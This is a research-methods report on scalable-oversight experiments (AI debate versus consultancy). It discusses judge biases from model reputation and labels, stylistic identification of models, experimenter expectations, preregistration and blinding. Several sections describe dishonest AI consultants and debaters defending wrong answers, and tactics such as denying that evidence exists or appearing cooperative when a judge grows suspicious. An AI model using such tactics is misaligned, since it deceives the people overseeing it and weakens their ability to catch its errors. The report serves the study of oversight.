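Whether a judge should hold a debater's behaviour against it depends on the behaviour. If a debater says that the dam stopped leaking in March and later that it leaked all year, at least one of those statements is false, and the judge is right to count this against the debater. A refusal to argue is not evidence about the dam, because it reflects only what the developer trained the model to avoid. Vagueness is harder to classify. A debater that cannot produce evidence when challenged probably has none, but the judge can conclude this only if the debater is trying to win.

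There is some evidence that the side with the right answer has a real advantage in persuading people. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, when people who received no feedback initially disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer in 81% of conversations where it was right and 48% where it was wrong. When the model just stated its answer without arguing, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the advantage seems to come from the exchange of arguments and not from the plausibility of the answers. But in these conversations each person talked to a model that was either always right or always wrong, so its record might have influenced them too.

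Jones and colleagues avoided that problem by pooling conversations in which the assistant's record could not predict whether it was right. Truth's advantage shrank to 81% against 71%, and removing the few conversations with concessions left it just short of statistical significance. The advantage also depended heavily on how confident people were in their original answer. It was about 17 points for people who were 90% confident and about one point for those who were 50% confident. Zero on this scale meant a pure guess, so a judge who has never seen the hidden text would usually be less confident than either group and probably gains little from the truth when only one side speaks.

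In a debate, the opponent can supply the knowledge that the judge lacks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about long texts and found that AI judges became more accurate. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. If the honest side had been winning only because its opponent lied clumsily, training should have reduced its lead. This suggests that truth has a real advantage in debate, though human judges may respond differently and more intensive training might produce tricks that these models did not learn.

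Experimenters should remove cues that a better liar could easily avoid, such as refusals, slow replies and odd formatting. They should leave in the contradictions and missing evidence that an opponent can point out. The fairest way to test whether these flaws persist is to give the dishonest side as much practice as the honest one.

### Transcripts with the substance removed

Experimenters could measure how much the remaining cues reveal by removing the substance from transcripts and asking new judges which side they think is right. An editor would replace the question, the answers, and every name, number, quotation and technical term with neutral labels, but keep the length, timing, layout, hedging and apologies. For example, a passage about a dye test might become "[Person] used [method] and found [result]".

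If the new judges score about 50%, the cues are probably too weak for people to use. A score of 60% would mean that the speakers' manner gives away some of the answers. About 200 independent verdicts give a good chance of telling these two results apart. The verdicts should cover many transcripts, since verdicts on the same transcript can share a mistake. If the judges in the original experiment learned the correct answer after each session, some of the new judges should too, because they may need practice to pick up the cues.

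Another group would read the opposite version, in which an editor keeps all the claims and evidence but rewrites both sides in the same plain style. Suppose judges score 78% on the original debates. If they score 51% with the substance removed and 77% with the style removed, they were almost certainly judging the arguments. If they instead score 70% and 58%, they were relying mostly on cues.

Even with neutral labels, a reader may see that a speaker contradicted themselves by defending first "[answer A]" and then "[answer B]". A contradiction is a legitimate reason to distrust a speaker, so the editor should delete it from the version without substance and keep it in the plain version. The experimenters should write this rule down before anyone sees the results.

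The test should cover every protocol in the experiment. In the NYU pilots, a dishonest consultant had no opponent to attack, so its evasions may have been the judge's best evidence. If the correct answer is easier to guess from consultancies than from debates once the substance is removed, cues are inflating judge accuracy in consultancy and making debate's benefit look smaller than it is.

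## Hiding which model is speaking and how reliable it is

Judges may also trust a speaker because of its reputation. Suppose the schoolteacher in the dam example learns that the consultant is a well-known model that answers 90% of engineering questions correctly. The teacher then has good reason to believe the consultant before reading its argument.

This prior can outweigh the argument. Suppose the consultant makes a weak case for the gate seal, one that is four times as likely to come from a consultant defending a wrong answer as from one defending a right answer. A teacher who knows nothing about the consultant starts at even odds and should end up giving the seal a 20% chance of being right. A teacher who starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should end up at 9 to 4, or 69%. The two teachers read the same argument and reach opposite verdicts. The second teacher is reasoning correctly, provided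 the 90% figure applies to questions like this one. But the experimenters wanted to know whether the teacher could catch a wrong answer, and a teacher who knows the model is usually right is less likely to reject one.

A strong prior can also make people look less carefully. Recchia and colleagues discuss two such biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contradictory information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people almost stopped answering "I don't know" once they had access to AI advice. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for the advice less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately, so their deference depended partly on motivation.

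### The same text under different labels

Researchers can measure the effect of reputation by showing people the same text under different labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One group read that a human had written the comments, another that an AI had, and two that a human and an AI had worked together. A fifth group saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

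The labels made little difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84 out of 5. But fallacious comments scored 3.35 when labelled as human, 2.53 when labelled as AI and 2.40 without a label, so the human label seems to have made people less critical, while the AI label changed little. Participants who believed a human was the main or only author also finished about three minutes sooner.

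In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. 556 people chose which version better matched the style. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw the labels reversed. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

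*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) also compared human and AI labels for written advice, and *Know Your Author* (2026) did the same for short fiction.

| Source | Measure | Labelled human | Labelled AI | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Logic of fallacious comments | 3.35 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* | Quality of advice | 3.91 | 3.60 | Not tested |
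| *Know Your Author* | Overall rating of stories | 4.72 | 4.52 | 4.37 |
| Haverals and Martin, people | Share choosing GPT-4's version | 61.5% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Haverals and Martin, AI models | Share choosing GPT-4's version | 64.1% | 29.8% | 49.4% |

The differences in the fiction study could easily be due to chance. In the advice study, advice that a model had actually written scored 0.59 points higher than human advice, about twice the effect of the label.

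The studies disagree about how much labels affect AI judges. Labels barely affected the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested, but they shifted the choices of Haverals and Martin's models by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. This may be because a judge can find a fallacy in the text, whereas a question of style has no definite answer, so the label can influence the judge more. A debate about a hidden text probably falls between these two tasks.

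These experiments contrasted people with AI, but oversight judges usually hear only from AI, so the name of the model matters more. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's writing, labelled with the true model name, a false one or none. The name Claude tended to raise scores, and the name Gemini tended to lower them. No comparable experiment in this report used human judges, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

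Hiding names doesn't remove all of an AI judge's preferences. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured their own even when the names were hidden. Showing the names weakened this preference by 0.09 ranking positions. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their Gemini judges had underrated GPT-3.5 as a debater because it was not a Gemini model. Experimenters who use an AI judge should therefore choose one from a different model family than the debaters.

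### Recognising a model without its name

A judge may recognise a model from its writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell very little when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, so much of the signal is in each model's word choice.

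Uniform formatting does not remove this signal. In a test with four smaller models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models had to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text. It stayed above 90% after another model reworded or translated the answers. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of one model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

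The classifier learned from 10,000 answers per model, far more than most judges have read. But people can develop some of the same skill. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), frequent users of language models distinguished human from AI text with 87.6% accuracy across about 9,000 examples. Telling one AI from another is probably harder. Familiarity seems to matter a lot, at least for AI judges. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the human author for 56% of stories by writers it knew of, and for less than 1% of stories by writers it didn't. A judge who talks to the same chatbot every day may likewise recognise it in a debate.

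Judges who can ask questions can identify a model more easily by asking who it is. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, discards votes if a model reveals its identity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models on the site by asking questions such as "Who are you?" Another 14 did not reveal their identities. But a model can be identifiable even if it never mentions its name. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's one-word answers with stored profiles. In a blinded test, the method identified all ten models using more than 90 questions each, and eight of them using only the best 20 questions.

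Anonymous comparison hides a model's identity from most judges, but not from a determined or very experienced one. Experimenters can instruct models not to identify themselves, check transcripts for model names before judges see them, and ask judges beforehand which chatbots they use. Experimenters should also avoid revealing the model's success rate indirectly. Judges who see the correct answer after every session can work out how often the consultant is right.

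The harm from a judge recognising the model depends on the protocol. In a debate between two copies of one model, the name applies equally to both sides and so favours neither answer. In consultancy, a single model defends a single answer, so the judge's trust in the model directly supports that answer. If two different models debate, a famous name could favour one side, so each model should defend the correct answer equally often.

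### An experiment with a mostly reliable model

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 106 freelancers and 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, is also the main test of how judges treat an AI they believe is usually right. In one question, judges had to pick the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed by a single word.

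Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, the first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of one of the two words. Everyone then adjusted the slider, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screen, and gave a final probability.

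The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.19). Neither group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone. The research questions may have been too poor to help. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

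Online research made participants more confident in the correct answer overall. But it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. This happened even among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One participant, unsure after researching a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

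Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. The pattern is worrying because correctly interpreted evidence about a false claim should, on average, count against the claim. But the evidence itself may have been misleading. GPT-4 learned largely from online text, so on the 12 questions it got wrong, participants may have found pages containing the same mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters would need to have people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

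The researchers did recruit ten people who used only web searches, but did not assign them at random. This group also averaged 73%, but its scores varied much more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions. If everyone in that second group had had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller figure suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as people would if they mostly followed the model.

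The experiment cannot show how much the statement about reliability contributed, because both groups read it. Participants might have trusted GPT-4 just as much without it, since many people already believe that AI is usually right. A third group that saw the same answers without the statement would have isolated its effect.

### Assigned and open consultancy as baselines

The model's reliability also affects which form of consultancy should be the baseline for a new protocol. A judge who always defers to the model scores only 50% in assigned consultancy, the ordinary form, where a coin toss decides which answer the model argues for. In open consultancy, where the model chooses the answer, the same judge matches the model's own accuracy, which would have been 75% on the questions used by Recchia and colleagues.

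*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should use the open version because it is usually a better way to get answers from an untrusted model. Roger proposes training the consultant with rewards based on how convincing the judge finds its justification. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model that would prefer to deceive people learns to choose them. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained their consultants this way, so their baseline was probably easier to beat than the one Roger had in mind.

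One reply to Roger is that true answers may not be easier to defend when there is no opponent. An expert could give a non-expert judge a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. The judge might accept either argument alone but could choose correctly after seeing both.

In another reply, a researcher who had worked on debate and consultancy experiments defends the coin toss. The researcher argues that when judges can score well just by deferring, a better protocol can't raise their scores much. Starting every protocol from even odds makes it easier to compare how much judges learn from each. The researcher agrees that open consultancy is a useful baseline, but thinks it should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

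Kenton and colleagues made that comparison with AI judges. In their open debate, one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the other defends the alternative. Judges were much more likely to notice that the model's answer was wrong in open debate than in open consultancy, but they did slightly worse in open debate when the answer was right.

The choice of baseline also determines whether misplaced trust shows up in the results. Suppose that when the model's name is hidden, judges are right 80% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Also suppose that showing a trusted name makes judges 10 points more likely to agree with the consultant in both cases.

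| | Name hidden | Name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy when the consultant is right | 80% | 90% |
| Judge accuracy when the consultant is wrong | 60% | 50% |
| Overall, assigned consultancy | 70% | 70% |
| Overall, open consultancy with a model that is right 88% of the time | 78% | 85% |

Judges catch fewer errors when they see the model's name, but their overall accuracy stays the same in assigned consultancy and rises by 7 points in open consultancy. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, whichever baseline they use.

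The earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and GPT-3.5, shows how deference to a model can improve judges' scores. Participants who first read an argument for each answer roughly tripled their odds for the model's own answer on average, while the other participants raised theirs about fivefold. But the participants who read the arguments gave less accurate final probabilities overall, partly because the model was right on three quarters of the questions, so deferring to it helped.

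Assigned consultancy is the better baseline for measuring how much judges learn from the arguments. Open consultancy is better for deciding whether a protocol would improve on asking a model and trusting its answer, and it is also harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol had outperformed people using open consultancy with a frontier model.

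### The case for telling judges

Hiding the model's identity makes an experiment less realistic. A company's staff will know which model they are supervising and will have seen its test scores. They will often know or be able to guess its answer too. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy", because the model's view can influence people even if nobody formally presents it. In their example, an evaluator must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human values. The evaluator may be inclined to believe the model because it is so often right about other things and because the company wants the claim to be true. A protocol that works only when the evaluator knows none of this may fail in practice.

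Some researchers deliberately reveal the models' names to keep the influence of brands in the study. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to problems about digital circuits. They knew which model was which and chose which two to compare, as they might outside an experiment. Because no group saw the same answers anonymously, the study could not separate the effect of brands from the effect of answer quality.

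Experimenters don't have to choose between blinding and realism. They can hide the model's identity from a random half of the judges and reveal it to the other half. Combining this with two protocols produces a two-by-two design with four groups of judges:

1. open consultancy, with the model's identity and record hidden
2. open consultancy, with both shown
3. open debate, with both hidden
4. open debate, with both shown

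Judges in the "shown" groups would learn the model's name, its true success rate on similar questions and the answer it gives when asked directly. Judges in the hidden debate group would not know which of the two answers the model prefers. Those in the hidden consultancy group would see the consultant's answer but not how it was chosen. Experimenters should prepare the transcripts in advance so that the hidden and shown groups read the same arguments, and should reveal correct answers only after a judge's last session.

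The results might look like this for a model that is right 75% of the time:

| Group | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, hidden | 80% | 48% | 72% |
| Consultancy, shown | 92% | 24% | 75% |
| Debate, hidden | 84% | 60% | 78% |
| Debate, shown | 88% | 48% | 78% |

In this invented example, revealing the model's identity and record cuts debate's overall lead from 6 points to 3, but raises its lead from 12 points to 24 on the questions that the model gets wrong. Debate would be protecting judges from some of the harm that the model's reputation does, but an experiment that reported only overall accuracy would suggest the opposite.

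This design needs many judges. Detecting a change in debate's lead takes about four times as many verdicts as detecting an average lead of the same size, and only a quarter of the sessions would involve a wrong answer from the model. Adding questions that the model gets wrong would raise that share, but would also make the stated success rate false for the questions judges see. Experimenters who can recruit more groups could reveal the model's name to some judges and its success rate to others, to find out which piece of information judges rely on.

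## Keeping the experimenters' expectations out of the result

A judge who knows neither the answer nor the model's name may still know what the researchers hope to find. This may lead the judge to read debates more patiently than consultancies, even though it doesn't reveal which answer is right. Even when everyone is honest, the researchers' hopes can also affect who takes part, what advice participants get between sessions, whose verdicts count and which statistical test the paper reports.

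### Researchers who judge and debate

Human debates are slow to collect. A co-author of the 2023 debate study by Michael and colleagues later estimated that each took about two hours of people's time, so a small team has good reason to take part itself. Six of the study's 19 participants were team members, who both debated and judged. Michael and colleagues had also been the participants in the pilot that settled the rules, including the length limits and the penalty for extra rounds. Most of the study's other participants came from the university's debate team, and students who debate for fun may like the idea that debate finds the truth.

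Someone who expects debate to beat consultancy could favour it as a judge, by giving up sooner on a consultant, or as a speaker arguing for the wrong answer, by trying harder in a consultancy than in a debate. Human consultancies lasted longer than debates, so there is no sign that judges gave up early. The speakers' effort is harder to check. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, though they don't connect this with anyone's expectations.

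The team also designed the consultancy protocol in June 2023, after four months of collecting debates. Researchers who have already seen how well one protocol works could unintentionally design a weak protocol to compare it with. The team gave consultancy some help by doubling the consultant's length limit and letting judges ask questions. It would still have been safer to design both protocols first and assign sessions to them at random throughout.

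The best remedy is to recruit outsiders as judges for the sessions that count toward the result and use team members only in pilots. A team that can't afford this should announce beforehand that its main result will exclude team members' verdicts in every arm, and should report those verdicts separately.

### The 36 debates that two authors judged

Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. One co-author later wrote that both judges were also co-authors.

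The published percentages fit 130 correct verdicts in 154 human debates and 71 in 96 human consultancies. Without the 36 perfect verdicts, 94 of the remaining 118 debates ended in a correct verdict, or just under 80%. Debate's lead over consultancy would shrink from ten percentage points to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is not a corrected result, because it removes the two authors from only one side of the comparison. Their consultancy verdicts have to go too, and the paper doesn't give those separately. Another author wrote that the pair did less well outside human debates, but gave no figures. Suppose they judged 20 of the 96 human consultancies:

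| Authors' correct verdicts in 20 consultancies | Accuracy of the other judges in consultancy | Debate's lead among the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 2 points |
| 15 | 74% | 6 points |
| 18 | 70% | 10 points |

Depending on these unknown numbers, debate's lead could almost disappear or stay the same. Finding out which requires the data for each session, including who judged it. The calculation is also biased against the study because it removes the two judges with the highest scores, which would lower any average. A fairer check would drop all six team members from every arm, whatever their scores.

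When the researchers acted as judges, they had not read the story and did not know the answer, and the software hid the other participants' names until everyone had filled in a feedback form. This is a good defence against the charge that they produced the result they wanted, because wanting it could not have given them 36 correct verdicts. They explain their scores by saying that careful judges avoid most of the mistakes people make in debates. If so, the scores are evidence for debate. Some of the researchers had worked on the two 2022 experiments in which short debates did not help, and they reported that result in the papers' titles.

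The difference between debate and consultancy also held (p = 0.0487) in a statistical model that let judges differ in overall skill and in how well they did under each protocol. But the model can't distinguish a protocol that helps judges from one that judges work harder at because they believe in it. Even small effects of expectation could matter, because a single debate verdict going the other way would have raised the p-value in the simple comparison from 0.04 to 0.06.

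### Instructions and live hosts

Participants recruited online learn about a study mostly from its first page. Carro and colleagues opened each survey with a page that described the study's purpose. Researchers have to tell people what they are agreeing to, but they can do so without revealing the hypothesis, for example by writing "You will read a discussion and choose the answer you think is correct." Writing "We are testing whether debate helps people find the truth" invites participants to help confirm the hypothesis. Researchers can explain the full purpose after the last verdict.

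Liu and colleagues took this approach in their experiment with detective stories. They told participants to choose the side accusing the real culprit, and did not mention bias until after the verdict, when they asked whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the people who had read an unmanipulated debate, 49% reported at least some bias, compared with 55% of those who had read a manipulated one. Unmanipulated debates may contain some slanted arguments, but many people probably found bias because the question suggested it. If the question had come first, they might have read the debate differently.

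A live host can reveal more than a page of instructions. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate and then discuss it in an online chat room. An author hosted these chats, posted neutral prompts written in advance, and closed each discussion after three to ten minutes. The script limited what the host could give away, but the host still chose when to stop, and a host who knew the answer could end a discussion soon after the group reached it. Accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, so there is no evidence that this happened. A program that posts the same prompts on a timer and closes every room after the same number of minutes would remove the possibility.

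### When participants guess the purpose

A "demand effect" is a change in participants' behaviour caused by their guessing what a study is about. The best evidence on online participants suggests that the effect is usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected, which did not change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect.

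In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) used 11 standard tasks from economics. They told some participants that the experimenters expected high responses and told others that the experimenters expected low ones. The two groups' responses differed by about 0.13 standard deviations on average. Asking participants to respond in a certain way as a favour had a much larger effect.

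For a judge's verdict, which is either right or wrong, 0.13 standard deviations is about five or six percentage points. That would seriously distort a study where debate leads by ten points. But participants in economic tasks can choose the response the researchers want, whereas a judge who wants debate to succeed still has to work out which side is right. The judge can only try harder, which may not help much. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people, half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful, and their answers were no more accurate than the other half's.

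Eager judges also distort a comparison only if they are more eager in one arm than in the other. This is unlikely if each judge sees a single protocol and doesn't know that another exists. Demand effects are therefore probably a minor problem in online experiments with one session per person. These findings are much weaker evidence about people who, like the participants in the 2023 study, work with a research team for months, know its members and judge under both protocols.

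### Feedback between sessions

Michael and colleagues held regular group meetings to discuss sessions that had gone wrong, because they wanted to find out how well debate works with practised people. The meetings did not leak answers, but they gave the researchers a way to pass on their own views about how to judge.

Most of the discussion was about consultancy and AI speakers, because participants already had plenty of experience with human debates. Some of the advice should have helped judges in consultancies, such as demanding a lot of evidence and confronting the consultant with a rival account of the story. Other advice helped dishonest consultants, who learned that they could deny that the text contained any evidence for the other answer, or appear cooperative when a judge became suspicious. Overall, the advice could have shifted the comparison in either direction.

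The meetings also taught judges to recognise cues. Participants heard that an AI defending a wrong answer might reveal the right one if asked to summarise the whole story, and that it often revealed its answer was wrong when asked about the other answer. This may partly explain why judges were right more often with dishonest AI consultants than with honest ones.

Researchers who want practised judges can finish training them before the sessions that count toward the results. Every judge should receive the same written advice and equal practice with each protocol. After training, the software can show the correct answer at the end of a session without comment from the team.

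### Excluding judges

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They also wanted similar numbers of judges with true and false beliefs about each topic. Where one group was too large, a script removed some of its responses at random, which kept the researchers' preferences out of the choice.

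Exclusions based on judgement are riskier. Suppose 60 of 100 judges are right in each of the debate and consultancy arms. A researcher notices ten debate judges who seem careless, eight of whom were wrong, and drops them. Accuracy in debate rises to 58 out of 90, or 64%, and debate appears to be better than consultancy. The researcher may honestly believe that all ten were careless, but nobody looked as hard for careless judges in the consultancy arm.

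To keep their expectations from influencing the result, Recchia and colleagues published the rules for their 192-person experiment in advance. They excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements until they reached the planned number.

Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute. This limit is sensible because it is at the top of the normal range for silent reading, but it was not in their published plan. Their main result was strong enough (p = 0.002) that the 29 exclusions probably did not create it. Researchers who add an exclusion rule after publishing their plan should report the result with and without it.

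### Labelling the errors

Researchers' expectations affect how they explain wrong verdicts more than how they count them. Michael and colleagues argue that better speakers would widen debate's lead over consultancy, and they base this partly on labels they gave to failed sessions. Their percentages are consistent with 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies. If those counts are right, the most common label for debates, that the honest debater made poor use of the evidence, covers only 11 sessions. The most common label for consultancies, that the judge could not get the key evidence, covers only 13.

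Annotators have to use judgement to assign labels like these. In both kinds of session, important evidence never reached the judge. An annotator can blame the honest debater for this in a debate, and that debater might do better next time, but in a consultancy with a dishonest speaker the annotator can blame only the protocol or the judge. This difference may be real, since a debate has an honest speaker who could have produced the evidence. But an annotator who expects debate to improve with skill may be quicker to call its failures fixable.

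An annotator who reads the full transcript can see which arm it came from. To prevent this from affecting the first judgment, someone outside the team could prepare a summary of each failed session that lists the evidence the judge saw, the evidence the judge missed and the judge's stated reasons, but omits the number of speakers. The annotator would use this summary to decide whether the missing evidence would have changed a reasonable person's mind, and only then read the transcript and decide who was responsible.

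Liu and colleagues had two researchers independently label 242 written explanations from judges. The two chose the same main reason for 80% of them before discussing their disagreements. Independent labelling reduces careless mistakes, but two members of one team may hope for the same result. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the labellers knew which debates contained manipulated arguments. This would have been easy to hide, because the explanations were separate from the debates.

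### Choosing the analysis in advance

Even a simple comparison offers many choices. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and 48.8% after a consultancy, a gap of 9 points. But the debate judges had started about ten points lower than the consultancy judges, so the difference in how much each group changed is 19 points. Both measures are defensible, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing both numbers will probably find good reasons to prefer the larger one.

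Preregistration prevents this. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the hypotheses, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the main statistical test. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were planned. A researcher on the 2023 study later wrote that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy had been the main one from the start, and that the team did not adjust its p-values for the other comparisons it made. A published plan would have let readers confirm that this comparison was the main one, which is especially important because its p-value was 0.04, close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

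The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 106 freelancers, shows how much an analysis plan can limit researchers' choice of which result to report. The researchers predicted that AI-written research questions would help people check GPT-4's answers, but their main planned test found no significant difference. A secondary planned analysis found that people with the research questions improved slightly less than the others (p = 0.010). The participants took part in two waves. The research questions seemed to do harm in the first wave (p = 0.027) but made no difference in the second. Without a plan, the team could have reported either harm or no effect and supported either equally well with statistics. The plan even specified that a final probability of exactly 50% would count as half a correct answer.

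In the four experiments below, each person took part in only one arm:

| Experiment | Sessions per person | Settled in advance | Changed or added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | Four questions | Eight hypotheses, exclusion rules, statistical models | Corrected errors in the plan; added simpler models because some planned ones did not work |
| Recchia and colleagues, 106 people | 48 questions | Three hypotheses, main tests, two waves of recruitment | Changed the instructions and pay between waves |
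| Liu and colleagues, 369 people | One debate | Main hypothesis, number of participants, when to stop | Added the reading-speed limit; halved the bonus; dropped a comparison with AI judges |
| Carro and colleagues, 507 people | One debate or consultancy | Minimum number of participants, from a statistical calculation | Combined individual verdicts into group votes |

When a preregistered study departs from its plan, readers can see where. Liu and colleagues list their changes and give reasons, so readers can judge them. For example, they dropped a planned test of whether human and AI judges differ, though they had the data for it, because they decided the comparison was less central to the paper.

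Carro and colleagues also protected their results by adjusting their p-values for the number of tests they ran. Debate's improvement over judges' initial beliefs remained significant after this adjustment (p = 0.028). Their voting results need more caution, because they formed the groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately. Different groupings of the same people could give different results, so averaging over many random groupings would be better.

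When researchers assign each judge to only one arm, they can't compare the same judge's performance under different protocols. The arms must also match in pay and everything else except the protocol. Carro and colleagues changed what they paid judges during the study, and debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour while consultancy judges earned £11.48. The higher pay might have led debate judges to read more carefully.

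### Analysis with the arms hidden

A plan can't anticipate every problem, so analysts still make some choices after the data arrive. Hiding which arm is which, as in physicists' blind analyses, keeps analysts' expectations out of these choices too. Renaming the arms A and B is often not enough in an oversight experiment. With 154 sessions in one arm and 96 in the other, anyone on the team would know which was debate. The number of rounds would also reveal it, and an analyst who expects debate to win will assume the more accurate arm is debate.

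To blind the analyst, someone outside the analysis shuffles the arm labels, assigning each real verdict to an arm at random while keeping each arm's size unchanged. This person also withholds details that identify the protocol, such as the number of rounds, until the analysis is final. Any difference between the arms is then due to chance, so the analyst can write the code, look for faulty records and decide how to handle judges who took part several times without learning whether a decision favours debate. The team then publishes the finished code, restores the true labels and runs the code once.

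## Testing whether the blinding held and correcting for leaks

Blinding can fail without anyone noticing. A judge may have read the story years ago, or may recognise the model from phrases it often uses. Experimenters can check for such failures by asking judges a few well-timed questions, and can then sometimes estimate how much a leak changed the result.

### Checks from the first question to the last

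The first check is to record the judge's probability for each answer before any argument, as Michael and colleagues did. These priors come from the same people and questions as the experiment, so they also show whether the arms started with similar accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancies. The judges' initial beliefs therefore explain almost none of the final gap.

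The second check is a separate arm of naive judges, who answer without seeing any arguments. It suits experimenters who worry that stating a prior will make judges cling to it. The naive judges should get the same questions as the other judges. Khan and colleagues collected 480 naive verdicts from people on 24 questions, but their main test with human judges used 47 other questions. Their naive judges were also more likely than judges who had read arguments to favour answers in a particular position, so the order of the answers should be randomised.

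Experimenters can also use a naive arm to find individual questions that give away their answers. If 20 naive judges guess at random on a question with two options, 15 or more will be right only about 2% of the time. Experimenters can run this test in a pilot and drop questions that 15 or more judges get right. They should also drop questions that five or fewer get right, because otherwise the remaining set would lean towards questions whose wording misleads people.

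The next check is to ask judges whether they had already read the story. Khan and colleagues thought it unlikely that their judges had read the stories, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1970s, but asking them would have tested this. The best time to ask is after the verdict and before the judge learns the correct answer. Asking earlier would give the judge a title to search for, and asking later would let judges who were wrong deny having read the story. Including an invented title in the list gives an idea of how many judges say yes regardless of what they have read.

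Activity logs record events during the session, such as a judge copying text or leaving the page for several minutes. Experimenters should decide beforehand which events count as suspicious, then report the result with and without the flagged sessions. The main result should include everyone. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that excluding participants can undo the benefit of random assignment, and excluding flagged sessions would do this if judges used chatbots more often in one arm.

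After judges give their last verdict, experimenters can ask them to guess what was hidden. The first question should be an open one about the purpose of the study, because a list of possible purposes would give judges ideas. Experimenters can then ask which model the judges think they heard, and whether they suspected that other people were doing a different version of the task. Asking judges which arm they were in makes sense only if the arms look alike.

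Experimenters can also ask judges what they based their guesses on. The answers may reveal a cue, but experimenters should interpret them carefully. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart trial in which investigators asked patients whether their guess rested on definite information. Some patients counted hunches as definite information.

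### Scoring the guesses

Medical researchers summarise such guesses with a blinding index. The Bang index, from 2004, is calculated separately for each arm:

Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all respondents, including those who answer "don't know"

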